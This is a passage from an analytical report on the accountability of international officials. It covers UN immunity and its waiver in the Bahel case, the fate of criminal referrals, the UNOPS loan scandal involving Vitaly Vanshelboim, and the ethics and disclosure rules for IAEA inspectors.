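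The court rejected Bahel's immunity argument for three reasons. First, the 1946 Convention requires an express waiver only for the UN itself. Section 20, on officials, does not use the word "express", so the judges could not conclude that an official's waiver had to be express. The treaty banning chemical weapons does require this for inspectors. Second, the UN had expressly waived his immunity. The judges thought the dates merely identified the case. The UN had referred the matter to the prosecutors, handed over documents and waived the immunity of several employees who testified. In January 2008 it confirmed in a second letter that it had meant to waive Bahel's immunity fully. Third, Bahel had forfeited any immunity by going through the whole trial without raising it.

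The second answer is convincing and would have settled the appeal. The third is harder to reconcile with the Convention, which grants immunity in the UN's interests, not the official's. The judges noted that only the Secretary-General may waive it. If an official can lose immunity by staying silent, one who has a bad lawyer or has been frightened by the police can give away protection that belongs to the UN. The precedents the court cited concerned people who claimed diplomatic or foreign state immunity, not UN staff.

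Because the UN had waived Bahel's immunity, the court did not have to decide whether taking a bribe is an official act. There is a good argument that it is not, because accepting free rent from a supplier is not part of any official's duties. But approving the supplier's references was part of Bahel's duties, and a trial can hardly consider the rent without considering the approval.

### How a waiver works

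The New York cases and section 20 suggest roughly this sequence:

1. A national authority asks the UN to waive a named person's immunity. In Bahel's case the prosecutors wrote directly to the UN and said what evidence they had.
2. The UN considers whether the conduct was official, since private conduct by ordinary staff needs no waiver.
3. If it was official, the Secretary-General applies the test in section 20: he must waive immunity if he thinks it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN.
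4. The UN's chief lawyer sends the decision to the prosecutors. The letter should make its scope clear, as the argument over Bahel's dates shows.
5. The UN decides separately which documents to hand over and which staff may testify. It may black out parts of the documents, and the national court decides whether to admit them, according to the United Nations (2023).

If the UN refuses to waive immunity, the court cannot try the official for official acts. The Second Circuit mentioned a 1999 civil case in which the UN informed a New York court that it was not waiving immunity for Annan. A prosecutor cannot appeal the refusal. The government can take a dispute about the Convention to the International Court of Justice, but section 20 makes waiver depend on the Secretary-General's opinion, so judges have little reason to replace it with their own. Waiting does not help, because the immunity continues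 after the official leaves the job. The government can still try to persuade the current Secretary-General, or the next one, to change the decision.

### The case for immunity

Immunity is meant to stop dishonest prosecutions, though in New York it also delayed an honest one by about a day. The UN employs people in countries where the government controls the police and the courts. If a staff member there reports that a minister's company is stealing food aid, the minister can retaliate by having her charged with fraud and finding witnesses against her. To outsiders, the case may look much like Bahel's. An exception for corruption, though it seems reasonable in Bahel's case, would therefore let hostile governments get around immunity by accusing staff of corruption.

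Staff who work in their own country are the most exposed, because they can't leave when the mission does and their families live there. A government can also influence officials without convicting anyone. If officials know that an unwelcome report could mean two years in pre-trial detention, some will write a milder one. The Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments would have little effect if a government could jail officials for refusing them.

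Two advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice show that these fears are realistic. In 1985 a UN human rights sub-commission asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian member, to write a report on human rights and youth. He did not appear at the 1987 session to present it. Romania told the UN that he had heart trouble, but in letters that reached the UN, Mazilu wrote that the authorities had refused him permission to travel and were pressuring him and his family.

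Romania argued that the Convention did not protect an expert in his own country when he was not travelling for the UN. In December 1989 the court unanimously held that section 22, on experts on missions, covered Mazilu even at home and against his own government. Without that ruling, any state could have silenced a UN expert by preventing him from travelling.

The second case involved Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In a 1995 magazine interview, he commented on some Malaysian commercial lawsuits in which, critics said, companies had influenced the courts. Two companies sued him for defamation, each demanding 30 million ringgit (then about $12 million), and more suits followed. The Secretary-General determined that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission and was immune, but Malaysia's government did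 not pass this finding on to its courts, which let the first suit proceed.

In April 1999 the court ruled by 14 votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune. Malaysia also had to ensure that he did not bear the legal costs. The court said national courts must give the greatest weight to the Secretary-General's finding that an act was official, and may set that finding aside only for "the most compelling reasons". It also said they must deal with immunity at the start of a case. This timing matters because a defendant who proves his immunity only after five years of litigation has already suffered most of the harm.

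Both men were experts, not staff, but staff who displease a government need protection for the same reason. But neither opinion took effect automatically, and immunity works best against states that are reluctant to break a treaty. The Mazilu opinion was not binding, and his position changed because Romania's government fell later that month.

### Objections to the present system

The Secretary-General protects the UN's interests and also decides whether a trial of his own employee would harm them. In a corruption case, these interests can weigh against a trial that should go ahead. A trial may reveal that managers ignored warnings or that a favoured project was a fraud, and he could honestly regard the damage to the UN as a reason to refuse to waive immunity. His power is greater because courts must give weight to his finding that an act was official. This rule strengthens protection against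 Malaysia's courts, but it also strengthens protection for officials who really were corrupt.

Annan granted the New York waivers during an international scandal, at the request of the UN's host country and largest contributor, and refusing would have badly damaged him. The waivers therefore do not prove that the Secretary-General's power to decide on waivers is safe. A small country asking about a senior official would have less influence. The public may also never learn of refusals that do not reach a court.

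One remedy would be to let an independent panel of judges decide on waivers. This would remove the employer's conflict of interest and still keep the decision away from the government that wants to prosecute. The judges would need access to confidential files and quick procedures, since Yakovlev's and Kuznetsov's waivers took only hours. The panel would make no difference in cases like Mazilu's, where nobody asks for a waiver.

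Another objection is that the UN is poorly equipped to find the evidence because it has no powers of criminal investigation. Its investigators can order staff to cooperate, but they cannot make an outsider such as Nishan Kohli talk, force his bank to produce records or search his house. The prosecutors could subpoena him and offer him a reason to testify. The Volcker inquiry and the task force did useful work without such powers, so internal investigations can start a case, although it is much harder for them to finish one.

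Where the crime took place can also make prosecution difficult. A country can usually prosecute crimes on its own territory, but UN staff often work in places where the courts barely function. The official's home country could prosecute instead, but its law may not cover crimes committed abroad. Laws that do cover them often set conditions. According to the United Nations, Oman can try a citizen who comes home only if the offence carries at least a year in prison where it took place. Bahrain also requires the act to be a crime in the country where it happened. If that country has no clear law against bribing international officials, prosecutors in the official's home country may have no case.

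### What happens to referred cases

The General Assembly has worked on this problem for two decades. A group of legal experts reported in 2006 on crimes by staff and experts in peacekeeping operations and proposed a convention to close gaps in jurisdiction. A note by the United Nations (2007) took up these recommendations. That December the Assembly adopted the first in a series of resolutions that urge states to establish jurisdiction over crimes their nationals commit while serving the UN and ask the Secretary-General to send credible allegations to the state of nationality.

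From July 2022 to June 2023, the UN referred 11 cases involving 11 people. Nine concerned fraud or corruption, including three false claims for staff benefits, and two concerned sexual assault and harassment. By the time of its 2023 report, the UN had heard of action in one of them.

The older cases suggest that governments did not simply need more time. The same report lists every referral since July 2007. The first 57 date from 2008 to 2014, so states had more than eight years to respond to them.

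| What the state reported by mid-2023 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an investigation or prosecution | 44 |
| It had opened an investigation | 10 |
| It was prosecuting people outside the UN who were connected to the case | 1 |
| Police disciplined the person, and the authorities dismissed the criminal case | 1 |
| It would not pursue the matter | 1 |

None of the 57 entries records a conviction of a UN official. Of the 28 that involved corruption or fraud other than false benefit claims, states reported some action in eight. Some governments may have investigated without telling the UN, so the 44 entries with no reported action may not all be cases of inaction. The UN's follow-up was also poor in the early years, and it recorded no reminder for nine of the 44.

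The situation had improved little by October 2025, when governments discussed newer figures. Ramopoulos (2025), in *Statement on behalf of the European Union and its Member States*, said most referrals remained unanswered. He was particularly concerned about corruption and fraud, and said that in some countries even a successful prosecution does not get the UN its money back. In CANZ's *Criminal Accountability of United Nations Officials and Experts on Mission*, Canada, Australia and New Zealand counted 36 new allegations of criminal misconduct so far that year and regretted that states had sent no information about most of them. Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, said the United States was dismayed that so many governments had not replied "despite multiple follow-ups".

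The convention still does not exist. The European Union is ready to consider one, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand welcome further talks. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/160 on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*. The United Nations explains that the resolution sent the experts' 2006 report to another working group, for the session that began in September 2026.

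### Immunity, weak investigation or national inaction

States requested a waiver of immunity in only one of the first 57 cases the UN referred to them, which suggests that immunity is not the main obstacle to prosecution. If it were, the referral list should contain many requests and some refusals. The one request concerned alleged drunk driving in Timor-Leste in which one person died, and the state opened an investigation. A few other states may not have asked because they expected a refusal, but that would be odd when the UN itself had referred the cases.

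After referral, national inaction explains most of the gap. Lack of jurisdiction may account for part of that inaction, but it is unknown how much, because none of the 57 entries records a state's explanation of any legal or evidentiary obstacle, and only four governments sent information for the 2023 report. Lack of interest is at least as plausible an explanation. A prosecutor in the official's home country would have to gather evidence abroad, often about money that did not belong to that country, for a trial few voters would follow.

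In the two New York cases, the crimes, the witnesses and much of the money were in or near Manhattan, and prosecutors there had the powers and the motive to pursue them. The General Assembly's system, by contrast, sends cases to the state of nationality, which may be thousands of kilometres away. The UN does tell its field missions to cooperate when a host state investigates, and where the host's courts are fair, prosecution there looks more promising.

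The referral list is seriously limited as evidence because it contains only cases that the UN found, investigated and chose to pass on. Immunity matters more in the cases that the UN missed or preferred to keep quiet than the single request suggests. Police cannot search UN offices or read UN files without permission, so the first evidence usually has to come from UN investigators, who cannot compel outsiders to speak. Immunity is therefore an indirect cause of some of the weakness of UN investigations.

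On this evidence, making waivers easier would by itself produce few extra convictions for corruption. It would not have helped with the 44 referrals on which states reported no investigation. Better investigators and earlier cooperation with the police would probably achieve more, and neither requires the UN to give up the protection that Mazilu and Cumaraswamy needed.

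## The UNOPS investment case

Vitaly Vanshelboim, a Ukrainian, held a more senior post than Bahel, who headed one procurement section. Vanshelboim was deputy head of the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) when the agency lent $58.8 million to companies linked to David Kendrick, a British businessman. During this period, Kendrick was giving Vanshelboim and his family loans and other benefits, which Vanshelboim kept secret from UNOPS. As an Assistant Secretary-General, Vanshelboim was fully subject to the UN's disclosure rules, so his case is a good test of a system in which officials declare their own interests.

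The fullest account is the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024). The case file had more than 9,000 pages and the two sides listed 50 pages of disputed facts, but the three judges relied mainly on what Vanshelboim had admitted. Kendrick has denied any wrongdoing.

### How UNOPS came to lend the money

UNOPS is based in Copenhagen and finances itself. It builds infrastructure, buys goods and manages projects for other UN bodies and for governments. *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge* (Lynch, 2025) recounts how UNOPS also tried to become an investor under Vanshelboim and its head, Grete Faremo, a former Norwegian minister. Its investment programme, S3i, was supposed to produce more than a million affordable homes, along with wind farms, in six countries. Vanshelboim's job was to find partners and develop projects that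 would attract private money.

The $58.8 million went to three Kendrick companies for housing and renewable energy. UNOPS gave another $3.3 million to We Are The Ocean, a nonprofit that Kendrick's daughter ran. Vanshelboim described the investments as unsecured loans, and the housing agreements gave UNOPS no claim to land or equipment if the borrower failed to pay. The companies defaulted in April 2022. UNOPS's chief financial officer told the tribunal that no houses had been built.

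Formally, Vanshelboim could only propose deals, first to the senior leadership team and then to a committee that assessed new projects. Faremo had the final say. But Vanshelboim supervised most of the committee's members, few of whom knew how to assess an investment, and UNOPS did not hire experts to help them. Members told investigators that he put them under extreme time pressure. He gave them either very few documents or far too many. When someone asked him to explain how S3i chose its projects and partners, he called the exercise "unnecessary and borderline humiliating".

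Faremo did not check his work closely either. She told investigators that she had trusted him to do things properly. Colleagues called him "Mr. UNOPS" because they credited him with saving the agency from bankruptcy years earlier. According to Lynch, an audit by KPMG's Finnish office found that S3i had largely bypassed UNOPS's procedures and put tens of millions of dollars into companies controlled by a single family.

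### What Kendrick gave the family

In January 2018 Vanshelboim signed a one-page agreement to advise Kendrick privately. He would receive no fee, but Kendrick would lend him up to $500,000 a year without interest, to a limit of $2 million. He would have until two years after leaving the UN to repay the loans. The agreement stated that his advice would not concern countries where UNOPS and Kendrick might work together. The judges concluded that he had drafted it to protect himself against later accusations.

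The table lists the main benefits he admitted. The last column applies the UN Ethics Office's 2025 guidance on disclosure statements, which may differ in detail from the rules at the time.

| Benefit | Amount | Duty to declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis sponsorship for his youngest son, from July 2017 | $1.2 million according to the UN, which he called "grossly exaggerated" | Yes, if he supported the son and the son was under 18, or under 21 and studying full time |
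| Interest-free loan | $278,092 used by January 2021 | Yes, once the debt passed $50,000 |
| Purchases on Kendrick's credit cards, 2018 to 2020 | About $18,000 according to the UN | Yes, as a benefit or as part of the debt |
| House repairs in New York State, and furniture for his flat in Kyiv and his son's flat | $2,835 and €8,215 | Yes, as a benefit or as part of the debt |
| Consultancy contract for his wife, under which, he said, she got a Mercedes | In dispute | Yes, if she earned more than $10,000 in the year |
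| Help with his eldest son's move to Spain | Not stated | Probably not, if the son was an independent adult |

The Secretary-General put the total at at least $3.13 million. The judges thought it unnecessary to settle the figure and referred to "hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of dollars".

Vanshelboim argued that none of this created an actual conflict of interest. At the hearing he said that Kendrick trusted nobody else at UNOPS and wanted a guarantee that Vanshelboim would stay. The judges did not believe that a businessman who had pursued UNOPS for years would insist on paying one of its officials before agreeing to a partnership. They also quoted an email from the son, who was amazed by the sponsorship because he was "not even a good tennis player yet". His father replied that part of his job was "to make insane things happen".

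### Why disclosure did not catch it

Vanshelboim's rank obliged him to file a financial disclosure statement every year, but public records do not show whether he did. The statements are confidential, and the judgment mentions none. The UN charged him under 11 paragraphs of staff regulation 1.2, but not under paragraph (n), which creates the duty to file. The only hint that he filed is the headline of a blog post, *UN Fat Cat Vanshelboim Has Citi Stock and Ukraine Property* (Lee, 2024), by a blogger who is fiercely hostile to the UN's leadership. The details about his stock and property may come from a summary of his statement that he agreed to publish, but that is a guess.

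The judges found that he never disclosed any of the dealings with Kendrick. If he filed financial disclosure statements, they must have left Kendrick out, and the outside reviewer would have compared his duties with a list of unremarkable assets.

Verification, the yearly check of a random sample of about 5 per cent of filers, would probably not have helped. If he filed for each of the four years from 2017 to 2020, his chance of being selected at least once would have been about 19 per cent. Even then, he would have had to document only what he had declared. His bank statements might have shown a transfer from Kendrick to a declared account, but they would not have shown purchases on Kendrick's own credit cards.

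An honest financial disclosure statement would have changed a great deal, though perhaps less directly than expected, because the committee that assessed the loans could not have read it. The reviewer would have had to spot the connection and tell Vanshelboim to withdraw from Kendrick's deals, and Vanshelboim would have had to comply. He also ignored his ordinary duty to report the conflict to Faremo, his head of office, which would have been faster.

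The UN relied on other declarations besides the yearly statement. In the forms he filed on his dependants for 2019 to 2021, he did not mention his wife's work for Kendrick's companies. He said he did not have to, because she would be paid only if she met certain goals. In March 2019 he wrote in a note to file that he was not aware of "any real or perceived conflicts of interest" between UNOPS staff and SHS, one of the Kendrick companies. The note was in effect a declaration about a specific partner, and it was false. Two years later he assured colleagues, without mentioning the loan, that he had never owned shares in SHS and so had no incentive to prop it up.

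More disclosure forms would probably not have stopped him. The case is strong evidence that self-declaration alone does not detect a senior official determined to hide a conflict of interest.

### Who raised the alarm

People inside UNOPS grew suspicious before the affair became public. Some committee members challenged Vanshelboim's proposals, and colleagues said this frustrated and angered him. In 2021 the senior leadership team began audits. The UN's internal investigators interviewed Vanshelboim on 7 December, by which time they had information suggesting that Kendrick was paying some of his personal expenses. The judgment does not name their source. The UN also put Vanshelboim on leave in 2021, according to Reuters' *Spanish court orders ex-UN official extradited to US in bribery case* (2025).

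Devex, the development news site for which Lynch writes, and the blogger Mukesh Kapila made the scandal public in 2022. The New York Times later published its own investigation. Faremo resigned and accepted responsibility because the losses had happened "on my watch". She has not been charged with wrongdoing, although the tribunal thought her extraordinary deference to Vanshelboim might make her liable for the losses too.

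It is unclear how UNOPS treated the people who had doubts. Neither the judgment nor Lynch reports that it punished anyone for speaking up. But a Devex headline about a review of UNOPS refers to a "culture of fear". That fits the accounts of the committee meetings, where members who voted against a Kendrick loan were usually voting against their own supervisor.

The investigators finished their report on 3 May 2022, and the UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023.

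### The 2024 judgment

The Secretary-General had also fined Vanshelboim twelve months' net base salary, held him liable for $63.6 million and withheld the paperwork for his pension. Vanshelboim accepted that his employment was over and challenged only the financial consequences. On 3 October 2024 the UN Dispute Tribunal rejected almost all of his case but reduced the debt to $58.8 million.

The difference of about $4.8 million was interest and fees under the loan agreements. The UN argued that an honest disclosure would have prevented the loans. The judges reasoned that, in that case, UNOPS would never have earned interest on them, so it could not claim the profits.

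Vanshelboim's best argument was that others had approved the deals. The judges answered that he had withheld the fact those people most needed to know, which was his arrangements with Kendrick. They reasoned that if he had asked permission for these arrangements, the Secretary-General would have either refused or barred him from Kendrick's business with UNOPS. His silence therefore caused the loss. He was liable for all of it, jointly with anyone else at fault, and could seek a contribution from them.

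This reasoning has a gap. If the Secretary-General had only barred Vanshelboim from the deals, UNOPS could still have lent Kendrick the money on someone else's recommendation. That seems unlikely, because the loans depended heavily on Vanshelboim's reputation and pressure, but the judges treated it as impossible. Their approach still gives disclosure rules considerable force after the event. The UN had to show that he hid his interest and that the loans would not have gone ahead if he had disclosed it, but it did not have to prove that each loan was a bad investment when he proposed it.

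The tribunal also found that Vanshelboim had committed fraud, a word the Secretary-General's decision had not used. The judges took their definition from a professional association of fraud examiners, which counts conflicts of interest and illegal gratuities as forms of corruption. They described Kendrick's payments as illegal gratuities even without proof of an explicit exchange, and said such proof would make them bribes. They did not find that Vanshelboim had taken bribes. Their standard was clear and convincing evidence, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a US jury would need to convict.

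Vanshelboim also said the process had been unfair, mainly because the UN had cut off his email. The judges pointed out that he had kept a backup, from which his lawyer eventually submitted about 20 documents.

### The withheld pension

An Assistant Secretary-General on the 2026 pay scale would take about 270 years to earn $58.8 million in gross base salary. Deductions from Vanshelboim's final pay therefore could not cover the debt, and the UN turned to his pension.

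The UN cannot take a former official's pension directly, because a separate body, the UN Joint Staff Pension Fund, pays it. But the fund cannot process the benefits without a separation notice from the employer, and the UN can withhold that notice, which puts pressure on the official to settle. If he agrees, the fund may split a lump sum between him and the organization. Earlier judgments allow the UN to withhold the notice only as a last resort, when salary and final entitlements are not enough, and the decision belongs to the Under-Secretary-General in charge of management.

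The UN is withholding Vanshelboim's notice until it has recovered the whole debt from him or others, which could take the rest of his life. The UN treats the measure as debt collection, so it is not among the nine disciplinary penalties in the staff rules. For a man who cannot pay, the effect is much the same as losing the pension. Unlike the EU's rules on pension deductions, the provisions the tribunal cited guarantee no minimum income and set no time limit.

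The UN uses the same tool for much smaller sums. In a case before the UN Dispute Tribunal (2025), the UN considered delaying a former staff member's paperwork over a sum of $23,677 while the investigation was ongoing.

### How much the UN has recovered

The UN has recovered very little, just over $6 million according to Lynch. That is almost certainly the $6,156,778 that Kendrick's companies paid in 2021, before they defaulted. The UN had already counted this payment against interest and fees, so none of it reduced the $58.8 million. There is no public sign that Vanshelboim has repaid anything.

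The case also casts doubt on the UN's overall figures. The amount the UN classed as recoverable from its misconduct cases of 2014 to 2024 evidently excludes Vanshelboim's debt, which alone is about thirty times that amount.

He appealed to the UN Appeals Tribunal, whose judgments are final. The Tribunal usually decides cases in panels of three, but *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025) shows that in October 2025 it referred his appeal to the full bench and was still deliberating. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the judgments announced on 25 June 2026 did not include one on his appeal. Three of the seven judges left five days later. If the appeal was still open then, their successors may have to take it up. No decision had been found by early December 2026.

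### The US charges and the Spanish ruling

The criminal case is separate and has not yet gone to trial. A New York court issued an international arrest warrant for Vanshelboim in January 2025, according to Arab News' *Spain court remands ex-UN official wanted by US for fraud*. He had moved to Spain about three years earlier. Police arrested him in Alicante in March 2025, and a judge ordered him held in custody.

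US prosecutors accuse him of taking at least $2 million in bribes from a British businessman, Reuters reported. The alleged crimes run from September 2015 to August 2023, a longer period than the UN's findings cover. The earliest benefit the tribunal dated was the tennis sponsorship of July 2017.

In October 2025 three judges of Spain's National Court approved his extradition. According to an AP report in Newsday, they allowed three of the six charges: bribery in an organization that receives US federal funds, honest-services wire fraud and money laundering. They refused the three conspiracy charges. Willkie (2025), a US law firm, reports that the court allowed two of five charges, not including money laundering. Both accounts include the bribery and wire fraud charges, which are central to the case.

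The Spanish judges wrote of a "corrupt relationship" between Vanshelboim and Kendrick, as quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Spain to extradite former UN official accused of accepting millions in bribes*. An extradition court decides whether to hand over a suspect, so the phrase is not a finding of guilt, which is a matter for the New York court.

The charges resemble those against Bahel, and the precedent from his appeal should help the prosecutors because it treats the US contribution to the UN as a federal benefit. Vanshelboim's lawyers might reply that UNOPS is funded by fees. To prove honest-services fraud, the prosecutors must also show that he took a loan from a business partner in exchange for official help, not just that he hid it. The Dispute Tribunal did not need to decide whether there was such an exchange.

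### The claim of UN immunity

Vanshelboim fought extradition in Madrid. He said he feared for his life, that the United States was persecuting him over a book he had begun about its interventions abroad, and that extradition would keep him from publishing it or offering it to Netflix. He also argued that the US courts had no jurisdiction, that he would face double jeopardy and that UN immunity protected him. The judges ruled that he had not substantiated any of these claims.

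His diplomatic immunity as an Assistant Secretary-General had ended with his job. He could still have functional immunity for official acts, but he faced the same difficulty as Bahel. He had recommended Kendrick's companies as part of his duties, but accepting a loan from Kendrick fell outside them.

The Secretary-General could have settled the question by waiving immunity or by stating that none applied. When Lynch asked, a UN spokesman declined to say whether there had been a waiver. He said the UN was ready to cooperate with national authorities and did not want to prejudice their work.

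Twenty judges later considered the case, apparently on appeal, and again approved the extradition. One dissented and wanted Spain to wait until the UN had officially confirmed that immunity did not apply, according to Russpain's *Spain approves extradition of former UN official to US in bribery case*. The majority was probably right about the outcome. The UN has dismissed Vanshelboim for hiding these payments and offers to help his prosecutors, so it is hardly trying to shield him. But the dissenter had a point about procedure. Immunity belongs to the UN, so an accused official's failure to prove it should not decide the matter, and a short letter from the UN would have removed the doubt. Without one, Vanshelboim can raise the argument again before a US judge, and he could not be faulted, as Bahel was, for waiting until after his trial to raise it.

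Extradition also needed the Spanish government's final approval. By early December 2026 there had been no public report that Spain had handed him over or that he had appeared in a US court. A UN spokesman had earlier mentioned criminal investigations in Denmark and Finland as well.

### Reforms at UNOPS

The clearest change is that Faremo and Vanshelboim have left. UNOPS has also started to account more openly for its reserves, which had grown from $159 million in 2017 to $360 million in 2021. That growth probably made it easier to start an ambitious investment programme. The 2024 accounts (UNOPS, 2025) include an annex on a pilot method for calculating and disclosing "liquid excess reserves". This should make it harder for future managers to build up a large surplus unnoticed, but it would not reveal a private loan to an official.

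Chris Lu dealt with the affair as US ambassador for UN management and reform. He told Lynch in October 2025 that the scandal had exposed weaknesses in oversight, audit and governance across the UN, and that comprehensive corrective measures were still missing three years later.

UNOPS could, at little expense, require every borrower to guarantee that it and its owners have given nothing to UN staff or their families, and make the whole loan repayable at once if the guarantee is false. UNICEF already makes suppliers guarantee that they have not hired its former officials too soon after they left. Kendrick might have signed the UNOPS guarantee anyway, but UNOPS would then have had a claim against his companies as soon as it learned of the payments, before the companies defaulted.

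## Rules for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

Weapons inspectors do not award contracts or steer loans, but they learn things that governments and companies would like to know, such as how a uranium enrichment plant works, and their findings can lead to sanctions against a country. The rules for inspectors therefore focus more on confidentiality and less on personal wealth than the UN's disclosure programme does.

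### Independence and secrecy at the IAEA

IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Article VII of the agency's Statute, its founding treaty, closely follows Article 100 of the UN Charter, which requires staff to be independent of governments. Unlike the Charter, it also bans staff from disclosing industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their official duties. A company that runs an enrichment plant has to admit inspectors who may come from a competitor's country, so it needs some assurance that they will not pass on its designs.

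*The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975), which the IAEA has since amended, imposes a broad duty of secrecy. Staff may not pass unpublished information from their work to any person or government unless their duties require it or the Director General authorizes it. They may never use such information for private advantage, and they need the Director General's written approval to publish anything based on it. These duties have no time limit, so an inspector who joined an engineering firm 15 years after leaving the agency still could not describe the plants she had visited.

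In practice it would be hard to say which parts of an inspector's knowledge are secret. An inspector who joined a private firm could not give it the layout of a particular plant, but she could hardly forget what she had learned about how such plants fail. The rule on inventions is clearer. The IAEA owns the patents and copyrights on anything its staff develop for it, so an inspector who designs a better tamper-proof seal cannot sell the patent to a manufacturer.

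The 1975 regulations are less strict about gifts than the UN's. The Director General may approve, only in exceptional cases, a gift, honour or payment from an outside source, even a government. Staff may vote but may not engage in any other political activity.

The regulations also differ on who can waive immunity. The Secretary-General alone decides whether to waive the immunity of UN staff, whereas the IAEA's Director General decides "in consultation where appropriate with the Board of Governors". The Board can also waive the Director General's own immunity. Consulting the Board makes it harder for one person to protect a guilty colleague, but the Board consists of governments, one of which may want to put the inspector on trial.

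The IAEA also applies the common Standards of Conduct, which it has issued as *Appendix A to AM.II/1 Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service*. In an older statement of values, the IAEA tells staff to "resist political pressure in decision making". Inspectors are more likely to need this advice than most officials.

### Declarations, outside activities and waiting periods

The IAEA asks for an annual declaration of interest instead of a full financial statement. When Sukayri examined the system in 2017, the human resources division and an ethics adviser reviewed the declarations for conflicts of interest and for gifts and honours, but no outside firm verified them.

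Even the UN's version of verification would not expose an inspector who took a government's money through an account she never mentioned, so the lack of verification matters less than it may seem. A short declaration may also be better suited to the conflicts that the IAEA sees. Its internal oversight office told Sukayri that the allegations it received typically concerned procurement, outside activities and recruitment, and that most involved undisclosed close relationships. A list of shares would not have revealed those relationships. But the IAEA's rules did not require members of recruitment panels to disclose their relationships with candidates, although an internal audit had recommended it.

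The IAEA was fairly open to outside activities. Its ethics adviser told Sukayri that the test was whether an activity would benefit the agency and keep the staff member's knowledge up to date. The adviser also considered that staff normally have to leave after seven years and must remain employable. If a company that makes radiation detectors invited an inspector to speak at its conference, the talk would keep her in touch with her field but also introduce her to an IAEA supplier that might later hire her. The adviser would have to weigh both, and Sukayri reported that conferences run by private service providers received particular attention.

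The head of procurement described three waiting periods to him.

| Situation | Wait |
|---|---|
| A consultant who used to work for a supplier wants to evaluate that supplier for the IAEA | One year after leaving the supplier |
| A former IAEA staff member wants to work for a vendor in the same technical area | Two years after leaving the IAEA |
| A former IAEA staff member starts a company and wants to take part in IAEA procurement | Two years after leaving the IAEA |

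The second rule lasts longer and applies more broadly than the UN Secretariat's one-year bar. An IAEA inspector who had never bought anything for the agency could still have to wait before joining a detector manufacturer, because she would know what the agency needs and how its instruments perform. The rule was meant to keep the vendor from gaining an unfair advantage while respecting former staff's right to work.

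Like the other organizations Sukayri studied, the IAEA had no legal power to enforce the waiting period against someone who had left. It had more control in the first and third situations, where it could decline to hire the consultant or refuse the new company's bid.

None of the three waiting periods applies to government jobs. An inspector could leave her post in Vienna on a Friday and start work at her country's nuclear ministry the following Monday, bound only by her duty of secrecy.

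### The ethics office since 2018

The IAEA set up a dedicated ethics function in May 2018, and a charter followed in April 2019, according to *Review of the ethics function in the United Nations system* (Roscher, 2021), a study for the Joint Inspection Unit. The Chief of Ethics, who heads the office, holds a full-time P-5 post that requires professional experience in ethics. The office handled 92 requests for advice or other services from May to December 2018, 202 in 2019 and 206 in 2020.

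The disclosure system changed much less. Roscher found that the IAEA still did not verify declarations, because it did not collect full financial statements. She encouraged ethics offices in this position to propose proper verification. She also regretted that the agency's leaders, unlike many senior UN officials, did not publish summaries of their interests. The annual declaration of interest has remained in use since then. The IAEA's job notice *Consultant* (2025) sought an expert to advise on the process, and its *Associate Ethics Officer(P1)*, with an application deadline of August 2026, lists helping with it among the duties.

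The agency has also strengthened its rules on reporting misconduct. The IAEA's *whistle blower policy* requires staff to report any information they have about fraud, corruption or other misconduct, and urges outsiders to do the same. Reports may be anonymous. The Chief of Ethics and the head of internal oversight share responsibility for the policy. Roscher dated the current version to May 2020 and pointed out a weakness at the IAEA. If the ethics office found no initial case of retaliation, the whistle-blower could not necessarily appeal to an independent body. Other organizations outside the UN's Ethics Panel, a group of ethics chiefs who review one another's decisions, had the same weakness.

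The ethics office's own independence was limited too. When Roscher wrote:

- The Chief of Ethics reported to the Director General, who appointed her and could remove her.
- She presented the annual ethics report to the governing body, but formally it was the Director General's report.
- Her contract ran for three years and could be renewed twice, for two years each time.
- The IAEA had no independent audit and oversight committee that could have advised on her appointment or dismissal.

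She had access to the governing body, and she could not take another job at the IAEA afterwards, which removed one reason to please its managers. But the two renewals gave her another reason to please them. The ethics office is still part of the Director General's Office, according to the IAEA notice of 2026. Any advice from it about Grossi's conflict of interest during his candidacy for UN Secretary-General would therefore have come from a subordinate.

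Member states follow the ethics office's work through a committee of the Board. In a statement to the committee, published by the Australian Embassy as *IAEA Board of Governors*, Australia asked for proper evaluation of the office's mandatory training. It also noted that the IAEA had been changing its rules so it could share information with the UN's ClearCheck database.

In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the committee that the number of staff supporting the Chief of Ethics had fluctuated and that it hoped for stable staffing. It welcomed the office's first in-person training designed for the Department of Safeguards, the part of the IAEA that employs the inspectors. The training, held about eight years after the office opened, covered ethical standards in laboratories. These standards are important because a technician who tampered with a sample could clear a guilty state, but inspectors in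 the field face different pressures. The rest of the statement was mostly about harassment, whistle-blowing and management training, with no mention of declarations of interest.

### Seven years and out

The IAEA's 2026 job notice states that the maximum tour of service for professional and higher posts "shall normally be seven years". The idea of limiting tenure goes back to the agency's Statute, which requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. The 1975 regulations still allowed permanent appointments, usually after two years of probation, and fixed-term appointments of up to five years, which the Director General could renew.

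The seven-year limit on service helps the IAEA keep up with the technology it inspects. Specialists from national laboratories or reactor operators bring recent experience that someone who left the industry 25 years ago would not have. The limit also stops officials from controlling a subject for decades or growing too close to the operators of plants they inspect repeatedly. Posts open more often, so people from more countries can serve. If everyone stayed exactly seven years, about 14 per cent of posts would become vacant each year.

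The same turnover means more time spent on training. Under a strict seven-year limit, if a new inspector needs a year of training before she can lead an inspection, she spends a seventh of her career at the agency preparing. Some cases also last much longer than any inspector's term. The IAEA has been investigating Iran's nuclear programme since the early 2000s, so under such a limit the people who took the first samples would have left long ago. Written records preserve the measurements, but they are less good at preserving a sense of which explanations inspectors have heard before.

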